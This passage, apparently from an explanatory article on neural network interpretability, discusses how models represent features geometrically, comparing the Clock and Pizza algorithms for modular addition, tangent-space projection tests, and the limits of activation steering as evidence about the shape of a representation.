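The same statistics can still lead to different shapes. Prieto and colleagues trained autoencoders with different numbers of dimensions on twelve features whose correlations form a cycle. With fewer than six dimensions, an autoencoder with a non-linear output arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it placed them in opposite pairs, and with twelve it gave each feature its own perpendicular direction. Predicting the shape therefore also requires accounting for the network's size and how it was trained. Developers of large models rarely publish all their training text, which further limits the approach.

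#### Modular addition

Modular addition wraps around, as on a clock, where 8 + 6 = 2. Researchers use it because small networks learn it perfectly and often place the numbers on circles. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59 and found two algorithms that start from the same circular embeddings.

In both, number a has the position (cos wa, sin wa), where w is a multiple of 2π/59. The Clock algorithm multiplies coordinates to add the two angles. The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers, which is

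cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The direction of the midpoint depends on the sum, but its distance from the center is zero when the numbers are opposite each other on the circle, such as 1 and 7 on a 12-hour clock. The Pizza algorithm should therefore give less confident outputs for such pairs, and Zhong and colleagues found this in a transformer with constant attention. When they isolated one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the network's outputs and the Clock formula about 75%. A plot of the embeddings alone could not have distinguished the two algorithms.

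McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both algorithms are versions of one more general procedure. In this procedure, each group of neurons has its own frequency and narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the network combines these sets to find the correct number. So even in this simple task, whether there are one or two algorithms depends on how abstractly we describe them.

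In *How to track your tangent space*, Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) used modular addition to test neighbourhood methods directly. They trained a network with 16-dimensional activations to add numbers modulo 53 while also reproducing a list of eight numbers that were mostly zero. The activations combined two circles for the addition with eight nearly straight directions for the list.

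The test projects an activation onto its local directions of change. An activation that moves along a straight line through zero changes in the direction it already points, while one that moves around a circle centred on zero changes at a right angle to that direction. The projection should therefore keep the list and remove the circles.

When Mackey and colleagues calculated these local directions from the effect of small changes to the input, the projection worked almost perfectly. The network could still reproduce the list, but its addition fell to chance. Keeping only the remaining part of the activation preserved the addition and badly damaged the list. When they estimated the local directions from nearest neighbours among the activations, the results were noisier because some neighbours came from different pieces of the data. This is direct evidence that mixing pieces can degrade a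 neighbourhood method's estimates, even in a network with known structure.

The network was also an easy case because it had enough dimensions to keep the two tasks apart and its circles were almost perfect. Large language models probably have neither advantage.

#### Interventions

Bhalla and colleagues gradually moved activations from the average for one value to the average for the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, and the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly. Unlike a plot, this experiment provides evidence that the model uses the difference between these averages.

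Successful steering does not show that the recovered shape is the only possible one. Suppose some direction v has no effect on the later layers. If steering along a curve φ(z) works, then steering along φ(z) + g(z)v has exactly the same effect for any function g. Steering therefore cannot distinguish a flat circle from one that ripples along v, although the two would look different in a PCA plot. Removing a subspace does not test the shape inside it either.

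The large interventions in the steering experiment on years in Llama 2-7b may also push activations farther from the curve than ordinary text ever does, so the model's responses to them might not reflect how it normally works.

Smaller steps avoid this, but they cannot fully determine the shape between known values. Many curves pass through the averages for 1950 and 1951, and telling them apart would require steering to points in between. But no year lies between 1950 and 1951, so there is no correct answer to compare with the model's output.
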